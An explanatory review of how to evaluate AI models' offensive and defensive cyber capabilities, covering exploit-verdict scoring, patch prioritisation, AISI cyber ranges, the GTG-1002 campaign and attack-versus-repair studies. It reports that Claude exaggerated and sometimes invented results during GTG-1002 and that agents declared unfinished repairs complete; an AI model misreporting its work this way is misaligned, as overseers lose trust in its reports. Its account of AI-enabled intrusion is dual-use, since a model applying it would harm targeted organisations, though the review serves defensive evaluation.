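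Defenders had few clues about which fixes were urgent. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Google's Android security bulletins during the study. Choosing the 152 candidates cost $1,164, about 4% of the project's total spending. A phone maker could afford the same screening and would learn which Linux fixes to ship first.

New models don't account for all of this speed. According to a 2023 report by two British agencies, cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, criminals could usually get an exploit within a week of certain critical patches, while 10% of devices might still lack a patch after four months. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) points out that most of the observed fall in exploitation times came between 2018 and 2023, before capable AI agents. Older models could help too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports that one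 of its authors exploited several serious flaws within hours using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the published descriptions and the projects' records of code changes. The gap between models on the same patches, such as eight exploits to none on Windows, is therefore better evidence of what a new model adds than a comparison with WannaCry.

### How to score a verdict

Microsoft publishes exploitability ratings with its patches, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Triggering a crash falls short of a working exploit, so most of the ratings may have been sound. But Xiao and colleagues say that Microsoft calibrates them to human researchers, and the ratings may become too optimistic as models improve.

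To score a model's own verdicts, evaluators need a set of flaws and must know which ones are exploitable. Suppose they have 200 flaws, of which 20 are exploitable, and the model flags 30 as exploitable.

| | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged flaws that are exploitable, here 15 out of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of exploitable flaws that the model flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. An attacker who picks flaws at random needs ten tries per success on average, while one who picks from the flaws the model flagged needs two. If each try takes three days, the model cuts the average time per success from 30 days to six, even though it writes no code.

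The defender can also save work by patching only the 30 flagged flaws, but this leaves five exploitable ones open. Using the verdicts to set the order of patching works better. At ten patches a week in random order, an exploitable flaw stays open for ten weeks on average. Patching the flagged flaws first and then all the others cuts the average to four weeks and eventually closes every flaw.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be a poor measure here. The model gets 180 of the 200 right, or 90%, but a model that called every flaw harmless would score the same. In VEX-Bench, answering "not affected" every time would score 70.7%, and the weakest of the nine models tested scored 71.1%.

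Attackers gain most from high precision and defenders from high recall, and a model can trade one for the other. If a model flagged 60 of the flaws in the example, including 19 of the 20 exploitable ones, the defender would miss only one, but the attacker would need just over three tries per success. Evaluators should therefore ask the model how likely each flaw is to be exploitable, as a probability, and report precision and recall at several cut-offs.

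Shi and colleagues report both measures for yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 72.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 76.3% and 87.9%, so GPT-5.5 would waste less of an attacker's time and Opus 4.6 would miss fewer flaws for a defender. The test included only 22 affected projects, so the gap in recall amounts to about three cases. Both models had far higher precision than OSV-Scanner, a conventional tool that scored 27.4%, slightly below the share of affected cases in the whole set. GPT-5.5 cost $1.08 per case and Opus 4.6 cost $0.60. The researchers allowed the models ten minutes for work that took an expert thirty.

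### Demonstration or written reasoning

An evaluator can ask a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable by exploiting it, or to explain its verdict in writing. A captured flag is hard to dispute, provided someone checks how the agent got it. Demonstrations can also show partial progress. Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026) divides exploitation into 16 steps, from running the faulty code to full control of the program, and a computer checks each step. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of 41 flaws in V8, while other models triggered the flaws but mostly stalled long before that. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown how far they got. *POMA* (2026) also proposes scoring the process of exploitation as well as the final flag.

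But a failed attempt is weak evidence that a flaw can't be exploited. Shehada and Qian's agents tried to exploit 38 flaws, ten of which already had published exploits. The agents failed on three of those ten, each time because they reached the $1,250 spending limit, so an evaluator who treated failure as proof that a flaw was unexploitable would have misjudged all three.

Each successful demonstration also produces a working exploit. Shehada and Qian's agents produced 17, and 64.1% of the Pixel software versions they examined still contained at least one of the flaws when released. Evaluators who use demonstrations have to guard the exploits, at least until the fixes reach users.

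Asking for a written verdict avoids creating an exploit, although a list of affected products could still help an attacker choose targets. A written argument can also give good grounds for thinking a flaw is harmless, for example by showing that no outside input reaches the faulty code, but it is hard to mark. In VEX-Bench, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases but the right verdict and reason in only 78.2%. Some of its errors were debatable. The researchers reviewed five cases in which the model had cited the settings instead of unreachable code, and found that both explanations fitted four of them.

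Defenders need to know the reason for a verdict even when the verdict is correct. If a product is safe only because a feature is off by default, a customer who turns the feature on needs the patch.

For most of the test, evaluators could ask the model to state in writing whether each flaw is exploitable. They could mix flaws that already have public exploits with flaws that several experts have independently judged harmless, which would let them mark the answers without creating new exploits. The public exploits should date from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Evaluators could ask for demonstrations only on a small sample, in a closed environment.

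## How are target choice and whole operations tested?

An attacker with a working exploit still has to decide whom to use it on. Thousands of organisations may run the vulnerable software, and within each one a few machines matter far more than the rest. Defenders face a similar choice when they have more flaws than they can patch this week. Both sides consider how likely an attack is to succeed, how much is at stake and how much work it would take. But attackers have to find out from outside what the machines do, while defenders can look it up. Google's attack specialists estimate that researching the target takes about a fifth of an attack's resources.

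### The defenders' ranking tools

Four public tools help defenders decide what to patch first.

| Tool | What it gives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A score from 0 to 10 for each flaw | How much harm the flaw could do in general |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | A probability for each flaw, updated daily | Whether anyone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days |
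| CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) | A list of flaws | Nothing, since it records past attacks |
| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | A recommended action, from watching the flaw to fixing it at once | Nothing directly, since it turns answers about attacks and their effects into a decision |

The tools can disagree sharply because they measure different things. Attackers may never use a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8. An EPSS value of 2% is the chance that attackers will use the flaw against anyone, not the chance that they will use it against a particular hospital. CISA adds a flaw to its list only after attackers have exploited it, and EPSS is trained on past attacks. If a new AI model suddenly made a whole class of flaws easier to exploit, both might be slow to reflect the change.

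None of these tools includes data on which machines an organisation has. CVSS and SSVC can take these details into account, but the organisation has to supply them. Someone therefore has to combine the public scores with local knowledge, and a model could speed up that work.

### Does any evaluation score target choice?

No public evaluation appears to score target choice directly. Most tests give the model its target. CyberGym and ExploitGym supply the program and usually a description of the flaw, and in FrontierCyber the evaluators choose the system and the goal.

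The closest research is on how defenders rank vulnerabilities. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) tested whether four models could make the judgements that SSVC needs, using 384 real vulnerabilities and twelve wordings of the request. The researchers warned analysts to keep checking the models' recommendations for false alarms and missed dangers. All four models, which include ChatGPT 4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now far behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence about a new release.

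*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* found that models given extra context usually rank flaws better than CVSS alone. They were competitive with EPSS at predicting exploitation but had no decisive advantage. These results are self-reported, and only seven of the 23 studies it reviewed made their code, data or prompts public. None of the studies ran a controlled comparison between models and human analysts that measured the analysts' decisions. The review also notes that ranking a flaw in general differs from ranking it for a particular machine, and that developers train most models on the general task.

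### A test with an invented company

Evaluators could test this judgement safely by inventing an organisation. They would write an inventory that describes what each machine does, who can reach it and which flaws it has, then ask the model to put the patches in order. The answers would be useless to a real attacker because the organisation doesn't exist. The flaws should also be invented, or at least newer than the model's training data.

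Suppose the organisation is a chain of clinics with five vulnerable systems and a team that can install one patch a week. Experts estimate the weekly chance of a break-in for each unpatched system and the loss that would follow. The evaluators show the model the inventory and the CVSS scores but not the experts' estimates.

| System | CVSS | Chance of break-in per week | Loss from a break-in | Expected loss per week |
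|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-records server | 8.8 | 1% | £2,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Public booking website | 7.5 | 4% | £300,000 | £12,000 |
| Payroll system | 6.5 | 0.5% | £1,000,000 | £5,000 |
| Test server without real data | 9.8 | 10% | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Lobby display screen | 9.1 | 2% | £5,000 | £100 |

A system's expected loss per week is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the weekly chance and *L* is the loss. A system that the team patches at the end of week *t* adds *t* weeks of expected loss, so the total for an order is the sum of *p* × *L* × *t* over all five systems. When every patch takes equally long, the best order runs from the highest expected loss per week to the lowest, as in the table. This example assumes that the experts choose that order.

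Evaluators can then score a ranking by how many pairs of systems it puts in the same order as the experts did (five systems make ten pairs), and by its total expected loss.

| Ranking | Pairs in the experts' order | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | £63,500 |
| Model A, which swaps the records server and the booking website | 9 | £71,500 |
| Model B, which swaps the test server and the lobby screen | 9 | £64,400 |
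| Highest CVSS score first | 4 | £134,200 |
| Random order, on average | 5 | £114,300 |

Models A and B agree with the experts equally often, but A's mistake costs £8,000 and B's costs £900. Measuring expected loss reveals this difference, but it relies on estimates that experts can get wrong. Evaluators should therefore have several experts make the estimates independently, and report both expected loss and agreement with the experts. Ranking by CVSS does worse than chance here only because the most severe flaws happen to be on the least important machines.

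Delay also matters in the example, because the clinics' expected loss is £38,100 for each week they patch nothing. Model A's order would therefore still be better to use if the experts needed more than about a day and a half longer to produce theirs. Comparing only the quality of the rankings would miss this, so the test also has to record how long analysts take with and without the model.

A harder version could include patches that take different amounts of time. Suppose the records server takes five weeks to patch because the team has to test the patch with medical equipment. The best order then ranks systems by expected loss per week divided by weeks of work, highest first. This figure is £4,000 for the records server, which is less than for the booking website or payroll. Patching the records server third gives a total expected loss of £170,900, compared with £215,900 if the team starts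 with it. A model that always put the most valuable system first would get this wrong.

A high score would be indirect evidence that the model could also pick targets for an attacker, since attackers and defenders both need to judge which machines are valuable and reachable. It wouldn't show how well the model can judge this from outside a network, without an inventory of the machines.

### AISI's cyber ranges

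A cyber range tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

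AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results, along with those of GPT-5.5, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which no earlier model had finished. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

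| Range | Model | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that completes half its attempts in the long run would complete three or fewer out of ten about 17% of the time. The real gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores. Still, a model's abilities can clearly grow between versions with the same name, so a developer that tests only an early version may underestimate the one it releases.

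The ranges were also easier to attack than a well-run company network. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. The models started with access to the network, and AISI had arranged the weaknesses in a chain. They never had to choose a victim, and in The Last Ones they had only about 20 machines to choose among.

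Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got equally far for an estimated $46, less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. The baseline for testing any new model should therefore include freely available models like GLM-5.2.

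### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with better security and no planted route, and published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

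Neither Astra model failed a completed run, so evaluators can compare their times without worrying about unfinished attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The newer model was 2.8 times as fast for about 39% of the cost. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models worked alone with their safeguards off, and AISI did not measure how much either would speed up a human attacker.

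Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. AISI switched off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, though the models still had no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test models starting from outside the network and from inside it.

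If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accidental advantage, the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better. The mistake matters more for anyone who wants to apply the result to real companies. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the range's security design, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help, given the security the NCSC commonly sees.

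### AgentCyberRange

In AISI's ranges, it is hard to separate an agent's ability to choose the right machine from its ability to break into it. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, came closer to testing target choice by including many machines that were irrelevant to the intended attack. They built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 played a part in the attack. An agent that picked machines at random would choose a useful one 28% of the time. Agents had up to 500 steps and two hours to break into as many machines as they could.

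GPT-5.5 did best, completing an average of 31.7% of the tasks over three attempts. It solved 43.9% of the tasks at least once in those attempts, so an attacker who can try repeatedly may do much better than the average score. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, excluding 12 runs that it stopped on safety grounds.

The agents wasted many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often can't set priorities as an experienced tester would, but they didn't score this ability separately. Their scoring also gave agents little reason to look for valuable targets, because it counted the machines an agent controlled and ignored their value. The instructions told agents to favour breadth. An agent that went straight for the most important database could therefore score lower than one that took over three minor servers. The researchers' software logs each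 agent's actions, so evaluators could calculate the share of effort that went to decoys.

Another part of the benchmark gives some idea of how much good target choice helps. Agents looked for 110 flaws in 15 web applications, with different amounts of guidance. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws when it had only the site's address, and 32.1% when the researchers also told it which pages were vulnerable. Adding the type of flaw raised the score only to 33.0%. Knowing which pages to attack therefore roughly doubled the agent's success, but the experiment didn't test choosing between websites.

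The effects of hints about the company networks are harder to interpret. A network map raised GPT-5.5's score only from 31.7% to 32.5%. Details of specific weaknesses raised it to 46.3%, but these details identified both the machines to attack and their flaws. Evaluators could measure the effect of target choice separately by naming the machines without describing their flaws.

Some of the networks also had antivirus software, honeypots (fake systems that reveal an intruder who touches them) or a defending AI agent that responded to suspicious activity. The attacking agents got past some of the antivirus software, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which could have alerted a real security team. A more realistic score would record how far an agent got before it set off its first alarm, as well as how many machines it controlled at the end.

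Cyber ranges can test defenders too. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how an AI agent responds to a break-in. It attacks a simulated network through real, published flaws or faulty settings, asks the agent to investigate, and marks the agent's findings against a checklist. A range could also include a list of unpatched systems, to measure how many a defending agent fixes, and in what order, before an attacker reaches them.

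### What people decided in GTG-1002

Real operations suggest which of these abilities an attacker needs from a model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

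GTG-1002's human operators chose the target organisations, approved the move from research to active attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and decided which data to take. The AI did most of the work in between, such as scanning systems, writing exploits and sorting through stolen data. A cyber range test that gives the model its objective resembles this division of labour fairly well. It can measure how much work the model saves an operator, but it doesn't test the judgements the operators made themselves.

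They may have had good reason to keep it, because Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time it saved them.

Outside researchers criticised the report because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders recognise the attack and check the account. Anthropic also didn't explain how it had arrived at the figure of 80% to 90%, and it had a commercial interest in showing how capable its model was and how well the company could detect misuse. Its announcement first gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The report is therefore better evidence of which decisions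 people kept than of how much the AI sped up their work.

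## Does the model speed up patching as much as attack?

Tests of whole operations measure only how long the attacker takes. The defender's work continues long after someone finds a flaw, and writing the patch is only one part of it.

| Stage | What a model can speed up | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Reproducing the flaw and drafting a report | Maintainers, who look after the code, decide whether it is a vulnerability and how serious |
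| Write | Drafting a patch, sometimes in under an hour | Engineers choose between possible fixes |
| Test | Running existing tests and writing new ones | Engineers review the change, and some tests need real equipment |
| Ship | Adapting the patch to older versions | Vendors follow release schedules and agree disclosure dates |
| Install | Planning the order of updates | Owners have to find a time when they can switch machines off |

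*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that AI repair still does best in controlled or pilot settings. It predicts that small businesses, open-source projects, power plants and water utilities will lag because they often lack money, urgency and expertise. Some of their older control systems also need custom fixes.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

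DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition of its kind to date. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked on open-source programs for around 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 and patched 43. They therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of those planted, up from 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. Engineers usually spend between 6 and 40 hours on a vulnerability, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*,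 so by these figures the systems were 8 to 53 times as fast. But the engineers' hours may include reviewing and releasing the fix, which the contest left out.

The average time also covers only patches that teams submitted, so it leaves out the 20 flaws that nobody patched. DARPA's announcement doesn't say when timing began.

DARPA also gave a cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost per success of any kind, including proving that a flaw exists or correctly judging a warning from another tool, so it is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of patching because the total includes spending on the search for flaws, and because several teams could patch the same flaw.

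The scoring rewarded speed, since a last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers dropped this rule and tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only the input its own team had found could fail.

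The organisers then checked the patches by hand. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, explains that a "plausible" patch, which stops the known proof and passes the functional tests, may still not be a correct repair.

The systems did less well on real flaws than on planted ones. They found 18 real flaws, six of them in C programs, and produced patches for 11, all in Java programs. The contest didn't measure attack, because teams could prove a flaw with an input that crashed the program and didn't have to write an exploit. Its results show that machines could write many patches quickly in 2025, but not whether they could have written exploits faster.

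### Attack and repair on the same flaws

To compare attack with patching, evaluators have to give a model both tasks on the same flaws. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* with 209 published memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program reads or writes memory. Attacking agents had to reproduce the visible effects of a known exploit. Defending agents had to submit a patch that could be applied and built, and that stopped those effects. Both received the same crash diagnostics.

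| Model and harness | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to 15.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 succeeded more often at attack than at repair. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, but the difference could be chance.

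The comparison between the two OpenAI models matters most for a release decision, because they ran in the same harness and GPT-5.5 is the newer one. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. An evaluator who used the older model as the baseline would have concluded that GPT-5.5 added a great deal to attack and almost nothing to repair. GPT-5.5 still failed 31 repairs, so it had room to improve there, but it failed only eight attacks, so an even better attacker could score only slightly higher on this test.

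The repair counts may overstate the number of usable patches, because a patch for these 209 flaws could pass without a check that the program still worked. An agent could therefore succeed by disabling the faulty feature, and a vendor could seldom ship such a patch.

Results also varied widely by type of flaw, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program kept using memory it had already released, but repaired only 11. For the 30 flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, the number repaired ranged from 18 for Opus 4.7 to 29 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The groups are small and another AI model sorted the flaws into them, but a developer who saw such a gap could warn defenders not to rely on the model's patches for that type of flaw.

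### Flaws without a public solution

A model may remember the exploit or the patch for a published flaw, so Heldt and colleagues built five more test environments around flaws with no public solution. Some were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and vendors had not yet patched. One environment was a specially constructed variant of a protocol. Seven combinations of model and harness worked on the tasks, with three hours for each. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

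| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no repair earned any credit. In two further environments, which tested flaws in cryptography, repair scored higher by 0.596 and 0.204. The researchers chose software they knew well, so counting the environments where each side scored higher can't show which side AI helps in general.

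The attack and repair scores also aren't directly comparable, because the two tasks had different success criteria. In the five environments without public solutions, a repair had to preserve the program's functions, while an attack had no such condition. Stricter marking of repairs may therefore explain some of the gap. But vendors also have to preserve a program's functions when they ship a patch, so dropping the condition would make the defenders' task look too easy.

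Results varied as much between models as between environments. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.593 for attack, almost as high as Opus 5, and had the highest repair score at 0.315. Withholding Opus 5 would therefore have done very little to limit attackers on these tasks, since they could already use GLM-5.3.

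The researchers also told agents where the faulty code was. This raised repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments, so part of the difficulty lay in locating the flaw. In a separate trial with GPT-6 Sol, they compared a structured review of the agent's own work with a general instruction to review it, and eight of nine pairs of runs tied. Repair scores in that trial were on average 0.067 higher than attack scores, but 0.167 lower when environment A was excluded.

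Heldt and colleagues measured success within a time limit, not speed. An agent that finished a repair in ten minutes got the same credit as one that needed almost the full three hours. The agents also worked alone, so the results don't show how much a model would help an engineer. Christoph Landolt co-wrote both this study and *The Oracle's Gambit*, the game that used estimated weekly success rates. The new study provides better evidence of what models can do, but the game would still need data on how long they take.

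### Patches that fail against the next attack

A patch can stop one exploit and leave another way in. To find out how often this happened, Heldt and colleagues looked at test intervals, stretches of a defender's work during which the software did not change. They counted only intervals in which the first exploit had stopped working and they had tried at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these 524 intervals, or 17.6%.

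The result shows that an evaluator who retries only the original exploit will pass some software that is still vulnerable. The share of finished patches that attackers could get past may not be 17.6%, though, because some intervals captured half-finished work, and many came from the same session, so one persistent flaw could count several times.

In another experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds. The attacker won 115 of them, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the program. The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what had happened to the patch. In one of these, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and got past it.

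Agents often reported that they had finished a repair when they had not. Of the 12 repairs that agents declared complete in the environments without public solutions, nine earned less than full credit. An evaluator who measured repair time up to the agent's announcement would have counted those nine as finished.

### A contest between attacking and defending agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set agents against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team used one agent to attack the opponent and another to defend its own machine. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

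| Outcome | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept all services running and kept the attacker out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any patch counted as success. The difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep the services running, or had to both keep them running and keep the attacker out. The researchers present these results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers.

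The evidence is fairly weak, because a test with 46 teams could easily miss a real difference. By a rough calculation, the gap between the attackers' 28.3% and the strictest defensive result could be anywhere from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers'. Defenders also started with full control of their machines, while attackers had only a network address. That is realistic, but it gave defenders a considerable advantage when there were only 15 minutes. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and they urge defenders to adopt tools of this kind.

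The contest shows that a careless patch can lose a team the match. Of the 11 matches with a winner, only three were won by stealing a secret file from the opponent. The other eight were decided by points that teams lost when their services failed.

### Fixes from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing provides the largest public record of what happens after a model finds flaws in other people's software. In May 2026, Openwall (2026), which runs security mailing lists, carried the figures from Anthropic's new disclosure dashboard. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2.

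| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Some reports in the backlog don't describe real flaws, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without announcing it. "Patched" means that maintainers released a fix, whether or not users installed it.

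A critic, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower figure. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number listed as fixed in Anthropic's own ledger of individual findings. It also reports only 15 new fixes since September.

The ledger probably misses many fixes. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. By November the dashboard had added 208 and the ledger 15, so the slowdown may be in the record-keeping rather than the patching. Garrity has also traced 442 public vulnerability entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It is fair to criticise Anthropic's data for this discrepancy, but even by the dashboard's higher count, seven out of eight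 reported flaws have no known patch.

Confirming flaws has also been slow. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed about a sixth of them, judging 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace, and in October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request and sort findings themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

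This saves Anthropic time but can create more work for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, 34 had been published by November. The curl project had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, and the outside firms also count real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix, so these results don't refute the 94.2%. Maintainers also rate flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the flaws for which the ledger gave both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%.

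In its May update, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the average left out every flaw that was taking longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

Companies that control their own code can patch faster than open-source projects. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to ownership, since these companies didn't have to rely on volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic gives no severity ratings for these flaws or installation times for the patches, so the flaws may have been easier to fix than the open-source ones. Still, a test that measured patching only at companies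 with their own engineers would overstate how much the model helps open-source projects.

### Time to exploit and time to install

Published real-world figures for attackers and defenders are hard to compare. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, gave the figures below for healthcare and other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The rest come from Semiconductor Engineering's article on the DARPA contest.

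| What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|
| Attackers exploiting a flaw | About 5 days on average |
| Fixing critical flaws in web applications | Median of 35 days |
| Fixing flaws on machines that face the internet | About 61 days |
| Patching outside healthcare | 60 to 90 days on average |
| Fixing all vulnerabilities | 252 days on average |
| Patching in healthcare | 491 days on average |

The 5-day and 252-day averages cover different sets of flaws, so the 247-day difference between them is not a valid exposure window. The average time to exploitation includes only flaws that attackers exploit, which excludes most flaws. Garrity traced 442 entries to Anthropic and knows of attacks on two. The 252-day average includes minor flaws that owners may reasonably leave for months.

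The result also depends on when timing starts and stops. A researcher may time an attack from the day the flaw becomes public or the day the patch comes out, which can be weeks apart. If attackers use a zero-day, they finish before either date, and the researcher has to decide whether to record the time as zero, record it as negative or leave it out. For defenders, timing may start when the patch comes out or when a scanner first finds the flaw on the owner's network. It may stop when the vendor changes the code, when half the machines have the patch, or when the last one does.

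These figures are second-hand and probably predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they can't show what the models of 2026 changed. Newer measurements, such as the median of 181 days for Linux fixes to reach Pixel phones, each cover only one product. For an admissibility test, evaluators need attack and patching times for the same flaws, counted from the same event.

### When the clock should stop

A sound test of patching speed measures the time until the defender has a patch that resists new attacks and preserves the program's functions. This includes time spent reworking versions that fail either check.

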